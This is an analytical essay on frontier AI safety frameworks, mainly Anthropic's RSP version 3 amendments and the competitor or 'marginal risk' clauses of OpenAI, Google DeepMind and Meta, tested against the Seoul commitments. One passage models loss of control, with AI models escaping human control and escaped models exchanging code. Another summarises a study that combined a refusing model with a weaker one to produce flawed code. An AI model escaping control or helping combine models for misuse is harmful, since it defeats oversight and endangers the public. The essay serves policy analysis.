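Anthropic must provide further analysis if it judges that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and if marginal risk is part of its case for proceeding. It must compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its judgement, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

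Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust is separate from Anthropic's investors and can choose some of the company's directors. When marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

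This is the strongest of the new checks because it gives people outside management a veto. It has two limits. Anthropic itself decides whether marginal risk played a major or a lesser role, and the approval applies to the Risk Report, which does not come out with every new model. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, but the rule on board and Trust approval doesn't mention those analyses.

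Outside review is required only if a report covers highly capable models and is so heavily redacted that readers could not properly judge its conclusions. Karnofsky would ideally have set this bar somewhat lower, but he explains that the practice is new, that a reviewer sees very sensitive material, and that the company could hardly rebut an unfair review without disclosing secrets. Anthropic has sought reviews earlier than it had to. In November 2026 METR reviewed one section of the August report after seeing a private version. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information from what METR published, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material.

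### Amendments from April to July

Anthropic amended the policy four times in under five months. In version 3.1, of 2 April 2026, it added to Appendix A that it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to make its models safer even where none of the scenarios applied, without committing to do so. Anthropic (2026) explained on its policy page that this had been true of version 3.0 as well, and that readers had asked for clearer language.

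Version 3.2, of 29 April, lets the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and requires the Trust to approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3, of 26 May, changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. It originally covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams, and now covers models that can stand in for one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps hundreds, throughout the design and use of a weapon.

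*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the most recent amendment, is effective from 8 July. It requires Anthropic to disclose, at least in general terms, when it has redacted something from a public Risk Report. Fewer employees are now guaranteed to see the complete report. Anthropic previously shared it with all staff who had regular security clearance, but now promises to share it with at least 200 people and gives the remaining cleared staff a version with minimal redactions.

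Version 3.4 also revised the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic had already clarified in April. Both promises of delay and the compulsory outside review depend on this threshold. There are now two ways to cross it. One is for the models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which means that AI capabilities improve, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to speed up further.

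Anthropic defines doubling as two years' normal progress in one year. If the effective scale of training normally grew by a factor of 9 each year (3 from more computing power times 3 from better algorithms), doubled progress would mean growth by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 in one year.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic counts the threshold as crossed only if the overall pace of progress increases. If AI tools just offset a slowdown elsewhere, the threshold is not crossed, however much slower progress would have been without them. A company could therefore depend heavily on AI for its research and still have no duty under Appendix A to delay.

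On 10 November 2026 Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, basing this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement of this on the company's policy page (*Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). According to a safety document issued the day before the filing, Anthropic's newest released model did not meet the threshold, though this judgement was somewhat uncertain. It is unclear whether any existing model counts as highly capable, but the promise that applies when Anthropic has a clear lead also covers a model it "will imminently develop". Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

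METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's evidence that Anthropic had crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in its assessment.

### Why Anthropic gave up the promise to stop

Anthropic's main argument is that safety is a collective action problem, because the risk of catastrophe depends on every leading developer. Anthropic argues in version 3.0 that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public. It says this situation has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

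Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models, as Futurism reported. Semafor quoted him as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

These arguments support having some exception for careless rivals, but Anthropic already had one. It could have kept the old promise and used the 2024 clause when needed. Karnofsky thinks this would not have been clearly wrong, but he gives two reasons against it. Staff would have had to follow two incompatible plans, one based on what they could achieve and one on what would make the risk very low. He also doubts that using the clause would have alarmed anybody. He expects other developers would have learned that a company can abandon its commitments once they become inconvenient, and he thinks an early, reasoned revision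 sets a better example than a late one.

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) described three difficulties with the old design. One was that tests seldom gave a clear answer. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but such uncertain evidence was unlikely to do so.

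The second difficulty was that governments had moved slowly and were giving priority to competitiveness and growth. The third was that Anthropic might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, whose highest security level for model weights, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND calls that level "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply with them easily, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

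On the third difficulty, Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the highest thresholds within about two years. He sees no plausible way to secure models against state-backed attackers in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it by a similar amount. He thinks that in the current political climate, pausing alone would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its rivals. He can imagine future circumstances in which pausing alone would be right, but he could not define them well enough to promise a pause in advance.

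He also believes the old policy was distorting the company's judgement. Finding that a model had crossed one of the top thresholds would have forced a very costly pause, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. Two weeks before it rewrote the policy, the company had determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a lower threshold for AI research, but admitted that "confidently ruling out" this was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

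This argument is serious, because a company that enforces a promise against itself has a reason to misread its own tests. But it supports letting outsiders judge the results as much as it supports dropping the promise. Anthropic took a step in that direction by providing for outside review, though reviewers only comment on its findings. Some of the pressure to misread tests also remains, because a finding that a model is highly capable can still require Anthropic to delay.

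Karnofsky and Anthropic differ somewhat on what prompted the change. Anthropic lists the political climate as one of its three reasons, while Karnofsky says that the weak prospects for regulation were not new and that the rewrite mainly corrected design flaws. He had been pushing for it for about a year. He also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression that it would bind itself to pause.

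The company's position has shifted somewhat since February. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November, chief executive Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. But he thinks the field must slow down enough to get through the present stage safely, and he proposes laws that would bind all leading developers. The same day, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the general release of its latest model by six weeks to improve safeguards against hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei said he might extend the delay in January, and he presented the steps in his essay as voluntary and unilateral.

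## Do the competitor clauses contradict the Seoul text?

The answer depends mainly on which risk a company's thresholds limit. If they limit the risk from the company's own model, each of the four main provisions conflicts with the Seoul text in at least some circumstances. If they limit only the risk the model adds to a world that already has careless rivals, OpenAI's clause and Google DeepMind's current test for misuse can be consistent with the pledge. Anthropic's 2026 policy conflicts with the text on both readings, because it sets no absolute or marginal limit at which the company must always stop. The Seoul wording better supports a limit on the model's own risk, though not decisively.

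### One release under two readings

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company limits the yearly chance of its model causing a catastrophe to 0.01%. Its safeguards keep the risk at 0.005%, and without them it would be 0.1%. A rival then releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, which raises the world's yearly risk to 0.1%.

The company considers releasing its own model without safeguards too, and estimates that this would raise the world's risk to 0.105%. The estimated increase is small because the company assumes that almost everyone who would misuse its model would otherwise misuse the rival's. Of the 0.1% risk from its model, 0.095 percentage points would exist anyway and 0.005 would be new.

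On the absolute reading, the release breaches the 0.01% threshold, since 0.1% is ten times higher than the threshold allows. On the marginal reading, it passes, because the model adds 0.105 − 0.1 = 0.005 percentage points, half the threshold.

Under the absolute reading, a company counts only the harm people could do with its own model, because the Seoul text refers to risks "posed by a model or system". It can still release the model if its safeguards keep that risk within the limit, whatever a rival has released. If the limit covered the world's total risk, one careless developer would stop everyone else from releasing anything, however safe.

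The marginal reading helps the company only if the baseline includes the rival's model. If the baseline were a world without generative AI, the unprotected model would add the full 0.1 points and breach the threshold.

If the baseline includes rivals, the result also depends on timing. The unprotected model would have breached the threshold the day before the rival's release but would comply the day after. Once both models were out, each company could truthfully say that it had added only 0.005 points to the risk from the other. Neither would have breached its limit of 0.01%, even though the world's risk would be more than ten times that limit.

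### The case for consistency

Each company writes its own thresholds, and the Seoul text does not fix their level or form. Before the Paris summit, the law firm Freshfields summarised the pledge as letting each company decide which risks are intolerable. Signatories must explain their thresholds, take outside input and give examples, but a company could do all of that for a limit measured against rivals' models. Such a limit would not have contradicted any accepted standard either, since there was no consensus on how to determine an acceptable level of risk (METR, 2025).

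Regulators in other industries also use comparative limits. Williams and colleagues cite GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"), a European transport principle that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. GAMAB gives competitor clauses only limited support, because it compares a new system with good existing ones, while the clauses compare a new model with a careless competitor's. Williams and colleagues also find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

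The closing definitions are also broad, letting companies base thresholds on "deployment contexts" as well as "other relevant risk factors". Under paragraph I, companies should consider the context in which they develop and deploy a model. An equally dangerous model that anyone can download for free is arguably part of that context.

The phrase "posed by a model" can also refer to the risk a model adds. If ten shops on a street already sell kitchen knives, few people would say that an eleventh poses a serious risk of stabbings.

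The most far-reaching argument comes from the preamble, which allows companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve if the companies publish their reasons. Read literally, this includes the stopping pledge in paragraph IV. The outcome that pledge serves is only that companies "effectively identify, assess and manage risks", so a company could argue that it now manages its risks in another way. Anthropic followed the preamble's procedure in its 2026 rewrite by announcing the change and giving its reasons at length.

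Anthropic also signed at Seoul after publishing its 2023 exception for extreme emergencies, and the two governments accepted it as a signatory. This suggests that some exceptions were compatible with joining. But the 2023 exception required an imminent global catastrophe and consultation with governments, so it only weakly supports the broader clauses that followed.

### The case against

The stopping pledge in Paragraph IV depends only on whether mitigations can keep the risks below the thresholds. Elsewhere, the signatories wrote in flexibility explicitly. They promised to assess risks during training "as appropriate" and to explain the role of outsiders "if at all", and they kept the right to withhold information if publishing it would increase risk. Paragraph IV has no such qualification about competitors, which makes it harder to argue that the signatories intended one but left it unstated.

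The EU's later code of practice is more explicit about comparisons with other models. According to Williams and colleagues, its security commitment appears to let companies measure themselves against openly available models, but it is less clear whether they may do so for other safety measures.

Paragraphs IV and V also refer to "pre-defined" thresholds. A company can reply that it defined a formula in advance, even if the result changes with its rivals' behaviour. But such a formula can let the company take more risk when its rivals do, just as a driver who limits himself to 10 kilometres an hour above the surrounding traffic can speed whenever everyone else does.

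A threshold that moves whenever it would restrict the company also fits poorly with the word "intolerable". In the invented example, the company had decided it could not tolerate a 0.1% risk from its model. After the rival's release, the company's unprotected model could still help the same people carry out the same attack. The company might say that only its own contribution has to be tolerable. But in paragraph II companies agreed to say when a severe risk would be intolerable, and the danger to the public has grown since the company first did so.

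Paragraph V also supports the stricter reading. Companies must monitor whether their safeguards remain adequate and identify additional ones "as needed" to keep risks below the thresholds. No matching provision lets companies remove safeguards when others have fewer.

The companies' own definitions are further evidence. OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline for biological and chemical weapons, Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI, and Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline in its threshold for new weapons. When Meta chooses which catastrophes to cover, it asks whether they could already happen without general-purpose AI. All four therefore use fixed baselines for important parts of their frameworks. Except in Meta's "uniquely enable" test, the companies mostly consider rivals later, when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

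Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also describes the company's previous policy as a commitment to reduce its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description omits the 2024 clause but is broadly accurate for the policy Anthropic had when it signed the Seoul commitments.

#### How much may "evolve"

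The Seoul preamble allows approaches to change because of "the evolving state of the science in this area". Of Anthropic's three reasons for its rewrite, the ambiguity of tests for dangerous capabilities is clearly scientific, the difficulty of achieving the strictest security alone is only partly so, and the slowness of governments is not. A rival's carelessness is not a scientific development either.

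Paragraph VI also calls paragraphs I to V "commitments" and has companies promise to adhere to them. This promise would mean little if a company could use the preamble to drop any of them. On a narrower reading that avoids this problem, companies may change how they test models, set thresholds and choose safeguards, but must still set limits and keep within them.

Critics of the clauses cannot rely only on the distinction between approaches, which may evolve, and outcomes, which may not. The three outcomes are very general, and none mentions stopping. The distinction protects the duty to stop only if paragraph IV is itself a fixed commitment, and the preamble does not make clear whether it is.

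#### Whether anyone could detect a breach

The Seoul text requires that it be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached. If the threshold depends on a rival, an outsider has to know how dangerous the rival's model is and how well its developer protects it. Williams and colleagues point out that companies may keep their safeguards secret, and that observing a model's behaviour may not reveal all of them. The frameworks do not explain how a company would make the comparison.

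This objection is strongest when the rival's model is closed, because anyone can download and test an open one. Absolute limits are also hard to check. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that even the fuller frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. An outsider would rarely have a figure like 0.01% to check. The requirement therefore counts against any vague threshold, absolute or relative, and somewhat more against those that depend on a competitor's secrets.

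### No authoritative interpretation

No signatory, government or legal scholar appears to have directly addressed whether competitor clauses are consistent with the Seoul commitments. In its summary of the pledge, the law firm Freshfields listed the duty not to develop or deploy a model if mitigations cannot keep risks below the company's thresholds. It mentioned no exception for rivals, but it did not discuss competitor clauses.

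Officials added signatories to the UK government's page on 7 February 2025, almost four months after Anthropic published its broader clause and three days after Google DeepMind published its own. The update did not mention either clause.

The companies' current documents do not settle whether their competitor clauses contradict the Seoul text. Anthropic's policy does not mention the Seoul commitments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to Californian and European rules but not to Seoul, which is unsurprising in a document about legal obligations.

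### Lowering safeguards, redefining a threshold and exceeding it

A company that reacts to a careless rival could do three different things, and the Seoul text treats them differently.

A company could lower its safeguards and still stay under its threshold. In the invented example, the company might remove one of several filters, raising its model's risk from 0.005% to 0.008%. That is still below the 0.01% threshold, so the release is consistent with the pledge on both readings. The company may have to amend its own framework, but the Seoul text does not require safeguards stronger than those needed to stay under the threshold.

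A company could redefine the threshold, for example by replacing "0.01% from our model" with "0.01 points more than rivals' models already cause". Paragraph II gives companies a good deal of freedom to do this, provided they explain the new threshold and say what would be intolerable under it. The preamble also requires them to give public reasons for the change. But if a company changes the definition because a finished model has just failed the old one, it would be hard to call the new threshold "pre-defined".

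A developer could instead keep its threshold at 0.01% risk from its own model and release a model that poses a 0.1% risk. Paragraph IV prohibits this, and paragraph VI commits the developer to following paragraph IV. On the marginal reading, the same release would not exceed the threshold.

The Seoul text uses the word "thresholds" for two kinds of limit. *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes them. "Enabling capability thresholds" mark the point at which a model could enable extreme harm without further safeguards, while "acceptable training or deployment thresholds" determine whether a model with safeguards in place is safe enough to continue with. Paragraph II of the Seoul text mostly describes the first kind, and paragraph IV, which refers to residual risks, mostly describes the second.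 A company can therefore keep its capability thresholds unchanged and still let competitors' actions influence how much residual risk it accepts.

The stopping pledge in paragraph IV applies if mitigations "cannot be applied" to keep risks low enough, so it does not literally cover a company that chooses to switch off a working filter. Most of the 2024 and 2025 clauses involve a choice of this kind. The sentence before the pledge in paragraph IV does cover it, because it calls for processes to continue "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Anthropic argued in 2026 partly that it could not achieve some safeguards alone, which is the situation the stopping pledge describes.

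### The four provisions

In the table, a conflict means that the provision would allow something a paragraph of the Seoul text rules out. Google DeepMind has two rows because it replaced its original sentence with narrower provisions.

| Provision | If the threshold limits the model's own risk | If it limits the risk added to rivals' models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025: adjustment of safeguards | Conflicts with paragraph IV if the model ends up over its limit | Consistent |
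| Google DeepMind, February 2025: adoption of protocols depends on others | Conflicts with paragraphs I to IV | Still conflicts with paragraphs I and II |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026: rivals count when it judges residual risk | Conflicts with paragraph IV if the model ends up over its limit | Consistent for misuse, doubtful for security |
| Meta, February 2025: "uniquely enable" test | Conflicts with paragraph II and, for development, paragraph IV | Conflicts if the model adds a large risk without being essential |
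| Anthropic, February 2026: no general duty to stop | Conflicts with paragraph IV, or with paragraph II if its only limit is a weighing of risks and benefits | The same, because it sets no limit on added risk |

#### OpenAI's conditional adjustment

When a rival is careless, OpenAI changes the safeguards it requires for models that have crossed a capability threshold, but keeps the thresholds the same. The question is therefore whether it would be lowering safeguards while staying within its limit or exceeding the limit.

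OpenAI's framework leaves it unclear whether its competitor clause contradicts the Seoul text. A model with High capability must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. If that standard still applies after an adjustment, OpenAI could drop only safeguards it did not need to meet the standard, and there would be no conflict with Seoul. But the clause does not repeat the standard. Its test is whether the adjustment would "meaningfully increase the overall risk", which concerns the added risk rather than the total.

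OpenAI's clause would not allow the release in the invented example, because the company must stay more protective than its rival, which has no safeguards. But it might allow a release with a weak filter that cut the model's risk from 0.1% to 0.06%. That release would conflict with paragraph IV on the absolute reading, since the risk is still six times the limit, but would pass on the marginal reading because it adds less than 0.005 points. The clause also requires OpenAI to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, which fits the preamble and paragraph VII on either reading.

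The clause would be harder to defend for Critical capability, where OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified suitable safeguards. If OpenAI lowered that standard because a rival was reckless, it would weaken the part of its framework that most resembles the Seoul pledge to stop.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no competitor clause. If a model's residual risks exceed acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy it unless further measures reduce them sufficiently. This rule is close to paragraph IV, at least for deployment. The document does not specify whether the rule would take precedence if OpenAI invoked the competitor clause in its other framework.

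#### Google DeepMind's dependence on others

The sentence in Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was the broadest of these provisions, because under it the adoption of all the protocols could depend on other organisations. Those protocols included testing models and checking them against thresholds. Paragraphs I and II require companies to do both, whatever their rivals do. Even a company that cares only about added risk has to test its own model to estimate how much risk the model adds, so the marginal reading does not remove the conflict.

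Under the current version of its framework, Google DeepMind deems its safeguards against misuse adequate if they have reduced "the increase in likelihood of harm" from a release to an acceptable level. It may consider how well rivals protect similar models when it judges this. This test is openly marginal, so it is consistent with the marginal reading of the Seoul pledge, and it helps that Google DeepMind published it in advance. On the absolute reading, the test could allow a model whose own risk is far above the limit, as in the invented example.

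Its security rule, under which matching other developers can be enough, is harder to defend. Matching their security is not evidence that either the absolute or the added risk is small, because all developers could pass while guarding their weights badly. Under paragraph III, the test is instead whether security keeps risks within defined thresholds.

This matters for the part of the stopping pledge that covers development. For misuse risks, Google DeepMind requires acceptable deployment safeguards only before an external release. Further development depends on security alone, and matching other developers' security may be enough to meet that condition.

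#### Meta's "uniquely enable" test

In February 2025, Meta made the comparison with rivals part of its critical threshold. If a rival's release meant that a model no longer met that threshold, Meta could carry on with the model without exceeding the threshold.

On the absolute reading, Meta's clause conflicts first with paragraph II. The critical threshold did not mark the point at which the risk from Meta's model became intolerable, because a rival's release could move a model below the threshold without making the model safer. Meta could then have continued developing a model it would otherwise have had to abandon, contrary to the aim of paragraph IV. The conflict is smaller for deployment, because Meta's rule against releasing high-risk models could still have applied.

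The marginal reading gives Meta only limited support, because Meta's test was whether an attack could happen without its model, not how much more likely the model made one. Suppose Meta's model would raise the world's risk from 0.1% to 0.2% because it is better known than the rival's and attracts new attackers. That increase of 0.1 percentage points would be ten times the limit in the invented example. But the model would not be critical under Meta's test, because the attack would still have been possible without it.

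Meta's 2026 framework removes most of this conflict because its test is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe. Development of a critical model may proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which is roughly what paragraph IV requires. But Meta still promises to protect a critical model's weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Paragraph III has no commercial exception, and competition could easily affect what a company considers practicable.

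#### Anthropic's 2026 policy

The Seoul threshold is hard to identify in Anthropic's current policy. It could be the capability thresholds together with the industry-wide recommendations, which describe what would keep catastrophic risks "reliably low". But Anthropic does not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. If this is its threshold, the policy allows Anthropic to proceed above it, which conflicts with paragraph IV.

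The other candidate for Anthropic's threshold is the judgement in each Risk Report about whether a model's benefits justify its risks. Anthropic would then never proceed above its threshold, because it would proceed only when it considered the risk justified. But paragraph II asks for a limit defined in advance, and this judgement is not one. The closing definitions do not help much, since they allow "other relevant risk factors" and a model's benefits are not a risk factor.

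The marginal reading does not solve the problem. Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain itself when it relies on a marginal argument, but does not specify how much added risk would be too much.

If the best available safeguards reduced the risk from Anthropic's model only from 0.1% to 0.03%, three times the limit in the invented example, the stopping pledge would bar the model on the absolute reading. Under Anthropic's policy, the company could acknowledge the risk, explain why it thought the benefits were greater, and continue, unless one of the policy's two promises to delay applied. Its statement that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases is weaker than the Seoul promise "not to develop or deploy".

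The conflict is greatest for new weapons and automated AI research, where Anthropic's own plan falls well short of its recommendations. Even its firm promises, such as keeping its current protections, carry no automatic consequence if broken. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a Centre for the Governance of AI commentary, Williams and Freund write that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not meet its unilateral commitments.

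Anthropic's best defence is the preamble, because Anthropic changed its approach openly and gave reasons. That defence works only if the preamble lets a company drop the duty to stop for largely non-scientific reasons. Williams and Freund also note that the earlier escape clause had made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. On the absolute reading, the policy had therefore been in tension with paragraph IV since October 2024, and the 2026 rewrite made the tension more obvious.

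### Permission to breach and actual breach

A clause that would permit a company to break the stopping pledge does not itself break it. Companies promised not to develop or deploy certain models, so a company breaks the pledge only by developing or deploying one. OpenAI could keep its clause for years without using it and still fully comply with the last sentence of paragraph IV.

Other parts of the Seoul text require companies to publish frameworks that "set out" thresholds and explicit processes, including processes for continuing only if residual risks stay below the thresholds. A framework can fail to do this on the day it is published, whatever the company does afterwards. This is the more immediate objection to Anthropic's 2026 policy, which has no such general rule, and to Google DeepMind's February 2025 sentence, which made its processes optional if others did not follow suit. Outsiders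 can check it by reading the documents, without access to any model.

To show that a company's conduct breached the commitments, an outsider would need a stated threshold, evidence that a model's residual risk exceeded it, and proof that the company went ahead anyway. A company that redefines its threshold first, or whose threshold adjusts automatically as Meta's did, could go ahead without a breach even if its model's risk exceeded the old threshold.

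## Does matching a less careful rival leave total risk unchanged?

A company that lowers its safeguards to match a careless rival will usually add some risk, and it will seldom know how much. If the Seoul pledge is read as covering only the risk a company adds, the competitor clauses are compatible with it only when that addition is small. A small addition is most plausible for misuse by people who already know of the rival's model and can easily use it, and least plausible for loss of control, where each extra careless developer adds another chance of disaster.

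Williams and colleagues examined the premise in most detail, in their October 2025 brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They think comparing a model with a baseline is generally sensible, and they see the intuitive appeal of the companies' argument that a safeguard achieves little once a rival offers the same help without one. But they doubt that a company can tell when this is true, and they worry about what happens when many companies reason this way.

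### Three judgments about a rival

Before using this argument, a company has to establish that the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would add no meaningful risk. If it were 80% sure of each, and the chances of error were independent, it would be right about all three only about half the time.

A company judging a rival's model risks overestimating its capability. Companies struggle to measure even their own models. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 without knowing for certain whether Claude Opus 4 needed them, and it would know much less about a rival's model. A rival's published results may be incomplete, exaggerated, or based on tests that are not comparable.

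A company that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous errs on the safe side by assuming that it is, as Anthropic did. If it makes the same assumption about a rival's model, it gives itself a reason to relax its own safeguards.

A company comparing safeguards may underestimate its rival's. Some of the rival's measures may be secret, and different techniques can give similar protection, so the absence of a familiar filter is weak evidence that its protection is worse. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies have rigorous methods for evaluating even their own safeguards. The comparison is easier for open models because users can often remove their protections.

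To judge the effect on total risk, a company needs to decide how large an increase is acceptable. OpenAI's clause rules out a "meaningful" increase and Anthropic's 2024 clause relied on a "small" one, but neither company gave a figure. The company would also have to work out which safeguards it could relax, and how far, without exceeding its limit.

Mistakes in these judgments are unlikely to cancel out. Williams and colleagues warn that a company may overrate its own safeguards and underrate its competitors', and that commercial pressure could reinforce both tendencies.

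### Would attackers have used the other model anyway?

For misuse, the added risk depends mainly on how many attackers would otherwise have succeeded with the rival's model. The unprotected release in the invented example passed under the marginal reading because 95% of its 0.1% risk would have existed anyway. The company stays within its limit of 0.01 points only if that share is at least 90%. At 80%, its model would add 0.02 points.

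Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold for the total risk of misuse to stay the same.

Matching a rival leaves total risk unchanged only if attackers know about the rival's model, a condition Williams and colleagues consider questionable. Attackers may not know, because information about dangerous capabilities is often not public. Someone planning an attack might try the most famous chatbot, even if a more obscure one would help more. If the company behind the famous one relaxes its filter, that person becomes more likely to succeed. OpenAI's duty to announce any adjustment helps accountability, but an announcement could also tell attackers which models to try.

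Williams and colleagues think attackers can probably switch models easily in most cases, but not all. Moving from a hosted chatbot to a downloadable model may require expensive hardware and some technical skill. These requirements would barely hinder a well-funded group, but they could stop the novices whom many capability thresholds are meant to cover.

**Attackers gain nothing from using both models.** Williams and colleagues rate this as unlikely, citing an experiment on models that have since been superseded.

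In that experiment, from *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tried to produce working programs with a deliberate security flaw. They used 100 programming problems, each with three possible flaws. They first asked a strong model for a secure program, without mentioning the flaw, and then asked a weaker model to add it. The strong models nearly always refused to write flawed code, while the weaker ones usually tried but often lacked the skill.

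Combining Claude 3 Opus with Llama 2 70B worked 43% of the time, while Claude 3 Opus alone never succeeded and Llama alone succeeded about 3% of the time at best. The gain was smaller when the weaker model was already fairly useful to an attacker. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, succeeded 25% of the time alone and 31% with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 graded the results, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

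The attack in Jones and colleagues' study worked even though the strong model's refusals stayed in place throughout. This shows that a well-guarded model can add risk when a rival is careless, which a company would miss if it tested its model in isolation. It also shows that refusals prevent less than they seem to, which slightly supports a company's argument that its filter achieves little. But the study did not test what happens when a company lowers its safeguards.

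The clauses mostly concern two models of similar overall ability, so an attacker would gain from using both only if their strengths differed, for instance if one were better at planning laboratory work and the other at writing software. Real models seem likely to differ in this way, but how much an attacker would gain is unknown.

The premise that matching a less careful rival leaves total risk unchanged is strongest when the rival's model is well known, free to download, easy to run and at least as capable in every relevant respect. Williams and colleagues note a similar view in biosecurity, where people may consider the added risk from one more laboratory working with a virus to be fairly low if several already do. The precedent is only partial, because those laboratories operate under strict oversight and AI developers do not.

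### Accidents and loss of control

The argument about attackers does not apply to harm from unintended model behavior. A person who gets dangerous health advice from one chatbot might not have asked another. If a company with 100 million users removes the protections against such advice, it exposes all of them, whatever its competitor has done. Williams and colleagues also mention encouragement of suicide and "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot harms a user's mental health. These examples show that risk can grow with the number of users, although the safety frameworks mostly cover larger catastrophes.

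Loss of control is one of the severe risks that the frameworks do cover. Suppose each careless developer's model has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control and causing a disaster. The chance that at least one of two such models does so is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%. With six developers it is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9%. The second developer adds 0.99 percentage points, almost as much as the first, so it cannot truthfully claim that a rival's earlier model makes its own contribution negligible. Several escaped models could also do more harm together, for example by exchanging code.

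The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* applies the same reasoning to biology, arguing that a laboratory with a 1% monthly chance of starting a pandemic does not become acceptable because another is equally sloppy. This is compatible with the precedent about viruses, because terrorists may learn little from one more laboratory holding a known virus, but the virus can still leak from each laboratory that holds it.

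Adding up each developer's risk can overstate the total in two ways, as the post acknowledges. One is that failures may share a cause. If all developers use the same training method and it either works for everyone or fails for everyone, six models could carry little more risk than one. In practice, failures are probably partly correlated, because leading developers use similar techniques.

The other is that two disasters may be no worse than one. A commenter on the post imagined developers who each have an 80% chance of building an AI able to kill everyone, with a 10% chance that the first such AI is safe enough not to do so. The risk of catastrophe is then 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.28% with three, so the third adds less than 3 percentage points. The marginal argument works here only because the first two developers have already made catastrophe very likely.

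Google DeepMind's current framework fits this distinction fairly well, since it lists rivals' safeguards as a factor in deployment decisions about misuse risks but not about loss-of-control risks.

### How standards can fall without any mistakes

Even if every company judged its rivals perfectly, Williams and colleagues see two ways for standards to erode.

#### One careless company resets the baseline

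When companies match their safeguards to their competitors', the least responsible company can set the standard for all. Suppose five companies guard their models well and a sixth releases an equally capable model without protection. Each of the five can correctly observe that the danger has grown and that its own safeguards now prevent less harm. But if all five relax their safeguards, total risk rises further, because attackers who could only have been helped by a well-known or convenient model can now use one.

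The sixth company's release gives the other companies the same excuse on the same day, so they do not need to wait for each other. Competition also gives them a motive. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has warned that "race conditions" can drive reckless decisions, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival would at least require it to strengthen its safeguards again if the rival improved. A rule that accepts matching, like Google DeepMind's for security, would not. Two companies that relaxed their safeguards to match a rival could keep citing each other after that rival fixed its model.

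*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), published a month after the Seoul summit, argued that if thresholds took account of the risk expected from competitors' future systems, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. In a later review of the published frameworks, Stelling and colleagues warned of a "collective weakening of standards."

#### Small increases accumulate

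Total risk can also rise more slowly, without any careless company. Suppose six developers each release two models a year, and each model adds 0.01 points to the world's risk, the most its developer allows. The total grows by 0.12 points a year, twelve times what any developer would accept from a single model. No developer breaches its threshold, because each release is measured against a baseline that includes the earlier ones.

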